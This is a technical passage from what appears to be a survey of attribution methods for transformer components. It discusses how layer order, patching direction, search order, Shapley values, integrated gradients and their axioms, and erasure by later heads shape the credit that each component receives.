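The models themselves tolerate some reordering of their middle layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Either change was catastrophic at the first layer, but the middle layers tolerated both, and swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama2-7B and BERT in random or reverse order, and performance declined gradually. Running those layers in parallel and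 averaging the results also caused only a gradual decline in Llama2-7B, except on math word problems.

The tolerance has limits. In the 36-layer model studied in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), skipping or repeating a block of layers destroyed accuracy if the block crossed a boundary at layer 6. Skipping layers after layer 25 was roughly harmless.

*Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that sets the order of its layers while it runs, in patterns that vary with the language and script of the text. Credits assigned in layer order would then follow different rules on different prompts.

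These experiments weaken the idea that each middle layer performs a step that must come exactly where it does. The order within a particular run still isn't arbitrary, since an ordinary transformer has only one. Layer order is a reasonable convention for describing how a prediction develops, but it doesn't determine how much of the prediction each layer caused.

### IG-Lens

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, uses layer order to divide a token's probability among layers. Let $h_L$ be the residual stream after layer $L$ at one position, and let $f(h)$ be the probability the target token would get if the model applied its final normalization, unembedding and softmax to $h$. The researcher picks some layers $L_1 < \dots < L_k$, ending with the last, and a baseline vector $h_{L_0}$, by default the average stream over the positions in the text. Each layer's credit is an integral along the straight line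 from the previous chosen state, with $\Delta_j = h_{L_j} - h_{L_{j-1}}$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{L_j} = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(h_{L_{j-1}} + s\,\Delta_j\big) \cdot \Delta_j \, ds = f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}}).$$

The second equality is the gradient theorem. When we add the credits, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the endpoints remain:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{IG}_{L_j} = f(h_{L_k}) - f(h_{L_0}).$$

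The sum is exact for probabilities, not just logits, and no step holds the normalization scale fixed.

But the integral is unnecessary here, because each credit equals the logit lens's probability at one chosen layer minus its probability at the previous chosen layer. Nguyen's default implementation doesn't compute gradients. It adds up the observed changes in probability along each segment, and the sum equals this difference however many steps it uses.

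In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The table shows the credits for four tokens of the answer. The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into two tokens. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 |
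| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 |

The word "capital", which repeats the question, is readable by layer 12, while the name of the city becomes readable only in the last two layers. This description is useful, but layer 12 is the first layer in the set, so its credit of 0.959 covers everything between the baseline and layer 12. The credits also depend on which layers are chosen. If Nguyen had left out layer 15, layer 16's credit for "anoi" would have risen from 0.59 to 0.78 with no change to the model.

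Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores whatever a layer contributes through the attention heads and MLP layers above it. If an early layer retrieves "Hanoi" in a form that only a later layer can turn into a prediction, the method gives the early layer no credit. Nguyen proposes to test whether ablating the layers with the largest credits does the most damage, but gives no results.

Nguyen goes too far in claiming that one can't have both total effects through the full model and credits that sum to the change in probability. A researcher could replace the layers' outputs one after another, keeping the earlier replacements in place and running the whole model each time. The successive changes would include effects through later layers and still add up exactly, but they would depend on the order of replacement.

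### Interaction effects in activation patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that patching one component at a time does not avoid the choice of order. Patching can go in two directions. Denoising runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and restores one component's output from the original prompt. Noising runs the model on the original prompt and replaces that component's output with its counterfactual value.

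Let $h$ and $h'$ be the component's output on the original and counterfactual prompts, and let $r$ and $r'$ be everything that reaches later layers by bypassing it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. If $\Phi(r, h)$ is the model's final score, then

$$\text{denoising} = \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r', h'), \qquad \text{noising} = \Phi(r, h) - \Phi(r, h').$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

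$$\mathrm{INT} = \Phi(r, h) - \Phi(r', h) - \Phi(r, h') + \Phi(r', h').$$

This interaction has the same form as the −0.4 interaction in the toy model, but it is between one component and everything that bypasses it. Denoising measures the component's credit when it changes first, and noising measures it when the component changes last. Noising, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe as the default way to measure a component's importance, therefore always includes the whole interaction.

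They also show what makes the interaction large. If $\delta_M = h - h'$, $\delta_B = r - r'$, and $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the states between the four runs, then

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects on the score add. Otherwise it tends to grow with the distance between the prompts and the curvature of the later computation.

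Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both credits for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect object identification prompts. The counterfactual sentences had three unrelated names. The table shows five of the heads, with credits in logits and ranks in brackets, where 1 is the highest credit.

| Head | Role | Changed first | Changed last | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
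| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | Suppresses the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Writes against the right name | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Head 9.6 seems to be the second most helpful head by one measure and the third most harmful by the other. Head 8.6 moves from near the bottom of the first ranking to the top of the second. Both measurements are correct; restoring a name mover helps a great deal when no other head is copying the right name, but much less when others already are. Head 8.6 does almost nothing by itself, because its effect depends on what other heads are doing.

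Across all the heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51. The credits are also averages over prompts, and they vary widely from one prompt to another. For 22 of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, the standard deviation of the changed-first credit was larger than its average.

The gap also appears outside GPT-2. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched in both directions on 71 pairs of prompts. The most important component, the attention in layer 24, had a much larger effect under noising than under denoising. Corrupting it did a lot of damage, but restoring it alone didn't bring back the original behaviour.

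### Four remedies and their limits

Switching from noising to denoising removes the interaction from each head's score, but it also hides heads that work only in combination, such as those that detect a repeated name. In denoising, the rest of the model runs on the counterfactual sentence, which repeats no name, so it can't use what these heads supply. Five of these heads rank among the top nine under noising but between 19th and 63rd under denoising.

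Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction itself. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, the correlation between the rankings rose to 0.92. On a grammar task whose prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, it was 0.99. But patching misses anything the two runs share, which is part of why the measures agree. When only the names are swapped, for example, both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching misses the heads that detect the repetition.

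A third option is to patch several components together, which captures interactions that can't be predicted from their individual scores. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

The researcher still has to know which components belong together, and testing pairs may not reveal this. Head 11.2's interaction with name mover 9.9 alone was only 0.008 logits, but its interaction with the three name movers as a group was 0.596 logits. Some interactions like this come from backup heads ("Components that erase, oppose or replace one another").

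Testing every combination of components would find all the interactions, but a model of any useful size has too many combinations to test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interactions as findings about the model. A large interaction indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompt or on other heads. The recommendation is sensible, but whether an interaction is positive or negative is a poor guide to a head's function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had expected backup heads to have negative interactions, but three of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups did not. Heads 8.6 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, although one helps the model and the other works against it.

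Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions were very small in transformers compiled from programs, which researchers often use to test attribution methods. So a method could score well on these models and still handle interactions badly in a trained one.

### Searches that depend on order

Order also affects which components a search keeps. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this with logic gates. Suppose a later component responds only if both $A_1$ and $A_2$ are active, as in an AND gate. A denoising search restores $A_1$ first, which changes nothing, so it discards $A_1$ as irrelevant but leaves it restored. Restoring $A_2$ then causes a large change, so the search keeps only $A_2$. If the search had started with $A_2$, it would have kept only $A_1$. Noising has the corresponding problem with OR gates, where either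 component is enough. The search removes one component without effect, and the other then becomes essential.

ACDC, a widely used algorithm for finding circuits, works backwards from the output, removing one connection at a time and leaving it out if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, lists the order of the search as a setting and reports one case in which the order affected the results.

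Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, keeping the threshold and the backward order of layers the same. ACDC normally visits heads in the order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. With counterfactual values as the baseline, the circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one. With zeros as the baseline, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections, and only 302 appeared in every run. The circuits gave the right name on 91% of prompts with counterfactual values and 88% with zeros, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one order's circuit to another's.

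## What the Shapley and integrated-gradients axioms guarantee

In the toy model, A gets a credit of 1 if we add it first and 0.6 if we add it second. We can compromise by taking the average, 0.8. B's credits of −0.4 and 0 average to −0.2, and the two averages still add up to the logit of 0.6.

These averages are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1951 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who worked on it. Their main appeal is that they are the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms, which are properties we might expect a fair division to have.

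### The Shapley value

A cooperative game assigns a worth $v(S)$ to every group $S$ of players, and an empty group is worth zero. Here the players are the $n$ components. The worth of a group is the logit when its members write their actual outputs and all other components write their baseline values, minus the logit when every component is at its baseline. The Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

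The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the formula averages $i$'s credit over every order. It's the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the worth of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two components get equal credit if each would add the same amount to any group that contains neither of them.
- **Null player:** a component gets zero if adding it never changes the worth of any group.
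- **Additivity:** if a game is the sum of two games, each component's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.

The proof uses the interaction terms from the previous section. Any game is a sum of simple games, one for each group $T$, in which the amount $I(T)$ appears only when all members of $T$ are present. In such a game, everyone outside $T$ is a null player and gets nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by completeness the shares add up to $I(T)$. Additivity then combines the simple games:

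$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the toy model, A and B each get half of the −0.4 interaction, so A gets $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and B gets $0 - 0.2 = -0.2$.

Additivity makes the credit for a logit difference equal to the difference between two credits, which seems natural for logits. It also rules out alternatives to the Shapley value that satisfy the other three axioms. For example, we could divide the total in proportion to the logit that each component produces alone. In the toy model, this rule satisfies those three axioms and gives A 0.6 and B 0, the same as direct logit attribution. Choosing −0.2 over 0 for B therefore depends on additivity.

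### What averaging over orders settles, and what it hides

Averaging over orders removes the need to pick one, but the credits still depend on the baseline. Suppose B's baseline is its usual output, $(0, 6)$, instead of zero. With B at that baseline, A produces a logit of 0.447, and the credits become 0.52 for A and 0.08 for B. The axioms hold for both baselines, but B's credit changes from negative to positive.

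*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows that three choices by the user define each method in a large family: the behaviour to explain, the way of removing features, and the weights for combining the results. The Shapley axioms determine only the weights, so methods that satisfy the same axioms can still contradict one another. The paper lists fifteen Shapley-based methods that between them explain four kinds of behaviour, from a single output to the variance of a model's predictions, and remove features in many different ways.

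The average of 0.8 also doesn't match any single experiment, because adding A changes the logit by either 1 or 0.6. The mismatch is worse with the third component, C, which copies the existing stream. The Shapley values are then 0.55 for A, −0.19 for B and 0.23 for C. Removing C from the full model changes nothing, so its 0.23 isn't the effect of ablating it. C still isn't a null player, because it changes the logit when A or B is missing.

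Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give an example with input features. They trained a model to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. They explained this prediction by fixing his attributes one at a time, in two different orders, and also by using SHAP, a widely used family of methods that estimates Shapley values. The table gives the credits in percentage points.

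| Method | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, then class, then age | −19 | −7 | +81 |
| Sex, then age, then class | −19 | +48 | +27 |
| SHAP | −9 | +24 | +41 |

Travelling in second class lowered the prediction in one order and raised it in the other, because its effect depended on the passenger's age. SHAP's +24 does not show this. Gosiewska and Biecek recommend reporting the interaction and how much each credit varies between orders. For the toy model, that would mean reporting A's credit as 0.8 (range 0.6 to 1) and B's as −0.2 (range −0.4 to 0).

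For a large model, even the average is an estimate, because there are too many groups of components to test and researchers have to sample orders instead.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, took a different approach, which they designed for a network's inputs. Instead of switching features on one by one, integrated gradients moves all of them together along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradient on the way:

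$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

A component's credit is the sum of this expression over the entries of its vector. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues started from two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero credit. Implementation invariance requires that networks that compute the same function get the same credits. They point out that completeness, which integrated gradients also satisfies, implies sensitivity, because if only one feature has changed, its credit must be the whole difference in output.

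*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes integrated gradients as the only method that satisfies certain desirable axioms, including these two. These two alone don't single it out, since Shapley values computed from a single baseline also satisfy both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four longer lists of axioms, each of which singles it out within a class of methods. A separate reason to use the straight line is that it changes every feature at the same rate, so interchangeable features get equal credit, which isn't true of a path that adds one of them first.

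In the toy model, the straight line from an empty stream is the proportional route from the previous section, along which the logit jumps to 0.6 at once. To make the function smooth, we have to restore the small constant that real models add inside the normalization:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The integral for B then has an exact solution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_B = -0.384\left(\sinh^{-1}\frac{5}{\sqrt{\epsilon}} - \frac{5}{\sqrt{25 + \epsilon}}\right) \approx -0.384\left(\ln\frac{10}{\sqrt{\epsilon}} - 1\right).$$

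A gets the rest of the logit. The factor 0.384 is the size of each gradient-times-input credit from the section on normalization. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, A gets 1.98 and B gets −1.38. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$, they get 3.31 and −2.71. Each hundredfold cut in $\epsilon$ adds 0.88 to the size of both credits, although the logit barely changes.

| Method | Baseline | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
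| Direct logit attribution | Empty stream | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | Empty stream | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Empty stream | 1.98 | −1.38 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, $\epsilon = 0.00001$ | Empty stream | 3.31 | −2.71 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value | B writes $(0, 6)$ | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | B writes $(0, 6)$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

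The constant exists only to prevent division by zero, so we learn little about A and B from credits that depend on it this strongly. The baseline causes this dependence. If we use B's usual output as the baseline instead, the line stays well away from the empty stream, so the constant no longer matters and integrated gradients nearly agrees with the Shapley values. The constant doesn't affect the Shapley values with either baseline, because they use only the endpoints, where the constant is negligible or the logit is zero.

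Researchers can use completeness to check the arithmetic, because in practice they approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. If we use ten evenly spaced points from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 1$ with the smaller constant, A gets 1.12 and B gets −1.12. The credits add up to zero instead of 0.6 because the whole rise in the logit happens before the first point. A researcher would notice this error by comparing the sum with the logit, but not by looking only at the ranking.

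### Checking direct logit attribution against the axioms

Direct logit attribution violates sensitivity, though it seems to be complete because 0.6 and 0 add up to 0.6. Suppose the baseline is a run in which A writes $(3, 0)$ as usual and B writes nothing. The two runs differ only in B, and the logit is 1 in the baseline and 0.6 in the actual run, so sensitivity requires B to get nonzero credit. With the scale held at 5, B gets zero.

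Since completeness implies sensitivity, something must be wrong with the claim that the method is complete. For a baseline stream $b$, the fixed-scale credits add up to the left side of

$$\frac{w_y \cdot (x - b)}{\rho(x)} \;\overset{?}{=}\; \frac{w_y \cdot x}{\rho(x)} - \frac{w_y \cdot b}{\rho(b)},$$

while the right side is the real change in the logit. The two sides match only if the baseline's logit is zero or the baseline has the same scale as the actual stream. An empty stream meets the first condition, which is why the credits add up to the logit. The axiom requires a match for every baseline, and direct logit attribution doesn't provide that.

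Direct logit attribution can also violate symmetry. Suppose a model has two components, which write $(3, 0)$ and $(6, 0)$. The logit is 1 with either one alone and 1 with both, so they are interchangeable and their Shapley values are 0.5 each. Direct logit attribution gives them 1/3 and 2/3. This isn't obviously a fault, since the second component wrote twice as much and a researcher may want to know that. The Shapley values are equal because the normalization makes the length of either vector irrelevant when it stands alone.

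### The case for the axioms

One defence of the axioms is that many alternatives do worse. Sundararajan and colleagues found that most attribution methods known at the time failed at least one of their two axioms. A plain gradient fails sensitivity whenever the output has levelled off. If the output equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Completeness excludes other rules, such as giving each component the average worth of the groups it belongs to. In the toy model, that rule would give A 0.8 logits and B 0.3, a total of 1.1 when there are only 0.6 to divide.

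DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass credit backwards through a network using a separate rule for each type of operation, violate implementation invariance. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, SHAP satisfies this axiom. Holding the normalization scale fixed has the same weakness as the LRP rules, because a network could compute the same logit without a separate division, leaving no divisor to hold fixed.

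The argument for implementation invariance is strong for input features, where the user wants to know what a model responds to, not how it was built. It is weaker for components, which are part of the implementation. Two networks with identical outputs may have completely different heads, and useful accounts of those heads should differ too. For components, implementation invariance therefore makes sense only when applied to the part of the network after them, where it requires that credits depend only on what that part computes.

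The axioms protect against specific mistakes, but they don't guarantee that a credit answers the researcher's question. The best-known negative result about them concerns this limitation.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether credits can show how a model behaves near a given input, such as whether the output would rise, or change at all, if a feature increased slightly. People often use credits this way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

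The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the credit that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. There are two further conditions:

1. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A baseline of zero usually does.
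2. The set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that have any given behaviour inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

An example with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. One model outputs $x$. Another model's output rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −2, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so by completeness the feature gets a credit of 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

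Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any credit, some model in the set they consider has both. With one feature, the credit depends on the difference between the model's outputs at two distant points, and the output can be rising or falling at the second point while that difference stays the same. With more features, linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

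To state the consequence, they treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The test looks only at the credits and decides between two local behaviours. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second, each for the least favourable model. For every such test,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

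Someone who ignores the credits and flips a coin achieves equality. The theorem therefore implies that the axioms alone don't guarantee that the credits are any better than a coin flip. This is a worst-case result, so the credits may still be useful for some trained networks.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would increase the output and at detecting which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

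They advise defining the task first and then measuring the answer directly. For example, one can test whether a model responds to any of ten pixels by varying them and running the model. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

How much the theorem matters for components depends on which effect a researcher wants to predict. A direct effect passes through only the final normalization and the readout, which don't form a rich set of models, and researchers can compute it exactly anyway. A total effect also depends on later layers, which can give the response almost any shape, so the theorem's warning applies there. The theorem concerns small changes, such as slightly strengthening a head's output, but the credits can also fail to predict the effect of a large change such as ablation, as C's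 0.23 showed. Researchers can measure the effect of either kind of change directly by making the change and running the model.

### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, on rankings of correlated input features. They want a ranking to be faithful (it agrees with the model's own credits), stable (retraining the model doesn't change it) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order). This sense of "complete" is unrelated to credits adding up.

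When two features carry nearly the same information, a ranking of them can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. Training can produce one good model that relies more on the first feature and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can be faithful to both only if it ranks the two features as tied, and then it isn't complete. Caraker and colleagues checked this four-line proof in the proof assistant Lean.

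They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% but leaves equivalent features tied. They also misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about what such methods fail to reveal.

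This result matters less for components than its title suggests. A ranking of the heads of GPT-2 small is usually a claim about that one set of weights, and retraining doesn't make the claim false. The limit matters for claims about a type of model, but researchers would have to match heads by function before they could ask whether a ranking was stable. Head 9.9 in a retrained network needn't correspond to head 9.9 in the original, whereas "income" is the same input feature in both.

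### How the methods perform on components

*Matryoshka attribution* compares many methods of ranking the attention heads and MLP layers in four language models, using twelve combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark. The researchers test the top-ranked components as circuits of different sizes, setting all other components to counterfactual values.

The first score in the table averages the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit keeps. A random ranking gets about 0.25, and scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. The second score averages how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, and gives more weight to small circuits. For patching, the first score is calculated from the published results for each task.

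| Method | Logit difference kept | Accuracy, favouring small circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP (scale and attention held fixed) | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Patching one at a time, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Patching one at a time, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 |
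| Learned mask (DBM) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients with ten steps does far better than a single gradient, which supports averaging gradients along a path. Thirty steps brought no further gain. But the axioms don't predict the ranking of methods very well. AttnLRP performs about as well as integrated gradients, even though it belongs to the LRP family, which fails implementation invariance. RelP belongs to the same family, but it freezes the normalization scale and the attention pattern, much as an attribution graph does, while AttnLRP lets credit flow through the attention scores. The performance gap between AttnLRP and RelP is consistent with the omissions described in the section on attribution graphs, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

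The paper's namesake method learns its ranking by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a circuit size at random, partly replaces the lower-ranked components, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Under ordinary gradient descent, the first step is, on average, a weighted version of integrated gradients with the mean subtracted, and later steps move away from it.

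Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these scores because they can't be complete. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, so their sum has no meaning. According to the paper, it matters more that the method optimizes the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. But the scores only rank components, so they can't support a statement such as "this head contributed 1.2 logits".

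Matryoshka attribution's lead of 2.06 to 1.30 also calls for some caution, because the method trains on the same kind of logit difference that the first score measures, and that score has no upper limit. On the second score, integrated gradients is almost level, at 0.47 against 0.48. The gap on the first score was much larger for single MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over eight tasks, Matryoshka attribution scored 6.2 and integrated gradients scored 1.5, no better than gradient times input.

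The benchmark tests rankings, so it doesn't show whether the credits sum to the total effect, and for components in different layers they generally don't. Integrated gradients moves the model's input along a straight line, and the components change in response. If an early head acts only through a later one, both can get full credit for the same change. The usual version, which MIB uses, also wrongly multiplies a component's total change by its average gradient, as if the component moved in a straight line too. The correct formula, conductance, multiplies the component's change at each step by the gradient at that step, then adds the results. With five steps, the rankings scored almost the same, at 0.83 for conductance and 0.82 for the usual version.

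### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

The comparison does not include Shapley values. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested SHAP on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are smaller units than components. The autoencoder had a dictionary of 32,768 features for the residual stream after one of GPT-2 small's middle layers, and the inputs were sentences from film reviews.

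They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell from the features whether a review was positive, then used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features. To measure each feature's real effect, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

With a neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed less well with the interventions. When Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened each of 116 features at the last token, the size of a feature's SHAP credit correlated at 0.28 with the size of its effect. The correlation for the direction of the effect was −0.16, not significantly different from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that the credits are causally right.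 Their conclusion is sound, since the three methods share a baseline and explain the same probe.

The experiment is a weaker test of SHAP itself. The credits explain the probe, but the interventions measure GPT-2, so a low correlation may mean that GPT-2 doesn't use the features as the probe does. The failure on direction also has a simpler explanation, which is easiest to see with the linear probe that they tested as well. There, a feature's average SHAP credit is

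$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the feature's average over the test sentences, and $\mu_j$ its average over the background sentences that serve as the baseline. Both sets of sentences came from random splits of the same data, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to arbitrary. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. For a linear probe the weight is the gradient, which is the natural quantity for predicting what happens when someone strengthens a feature.

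Credits for individual sentences avoid this averaging, and they did somewhat better on direction. Among features active in the sentence, they correlated with ablation effects at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged credits.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the features whose activity had changed, with a score of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52, although GPT-2's logits moved in the right direction in 77% of cases. They suspect that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

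## Components that erase, oppose or replace one another

In the toy model, A and B write the same vectors whatever the other does, but in a trained transformer, some later components cancel what earlier ones wrote, oppose it, or write more when it is missing. Direct logit attribution can't show this because it uses a single run, and ablating one component at a time can hide it too.

Suppose we add two heads to the toy model. An early head W writes $(2, 0)$, and a later head K reads W's vector and writes its negative, $(-2, 0)$. The final stream is still $(3, 4)$ and the logit is still 0.6. Direct logit attribution gives W a credit of $2/5 = 0.4$ and K a credit of −0.4, so the credits still sum to the logit.

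Recomputing the scale doesn't fix this. If we subtract W's vector from the final stream, K's vector remains, so the stream becomes $(1, 4)$ and the logit falls to 0.24, which gives W a direct effect of 0.36. But if we ablate W during the forward pass, K has nothing to cancel and writes nothing, so the logit stays at 0.6 and W's total effect is zero.

### A head whose output later heads remove

Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head like W in gelu-4l, a small four-layer language model. They searched for components whose output disappears from the residual stream partway through the run, using a measure they call the projection ratio:

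$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

If $b$ is a head's output and $a$ is the stream, a ratio of 1 means the stream contains all of $b$, and 0 means it contains none. For head 0.2, the median ratio over 300 texts from the training data was about 1 until the end of layer 1 and about 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of those layer 2 heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2. Their ratios summed to a median of −0.903, so they removed about nine tenths of head 0.2's output.

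To check that the six heads were responding to head 0.2, Dao and colleagues subtracted its output from the input that determines what the layer-2 heads copy, while everything else in the model still received the original output. The six heads then stopped removing head 0.2's output, and much of it stayed in the stream. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that a model might learn to erase information because the stream has limited room, and clearing what only the early layers need makes space for something else.

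Dao and colleagues then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would be misleading, and gave four examples. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. After "I went to university at Michigan", it preferred "State" to "University" by 1.89. Head 0.2 had sizeable credit on all four. Replacing a head's input with unrelated text of the same length hardly changed the credit of head 0.2, but greatly changed the credits of the heads that ranked highest on each prompt. Head 0.2 probably tracks position, so it couldn't have identified "bottom" as the right word.

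The layer-2 heads remove most of the vector before it reaches the output, which is stronger evidence that the credit is wrong than the replacement test. That test alone doesn't prove it, because a vector that is the same for every text can still raise one token's logit relative to another's, as a bias does.

If the six heads remove head 0.2's output, their credits should offset its credit. Dao and colleagues compared these credits at about 30,000 positions, using the difference between the model's top two predictions. The correlation was only −0.159, but the six heads also have other functions. When the researchers kept only the part of the heads' output that came from head 0.2's vector, the correlation was −0.716, compared with the −1 that perfect removal would give.

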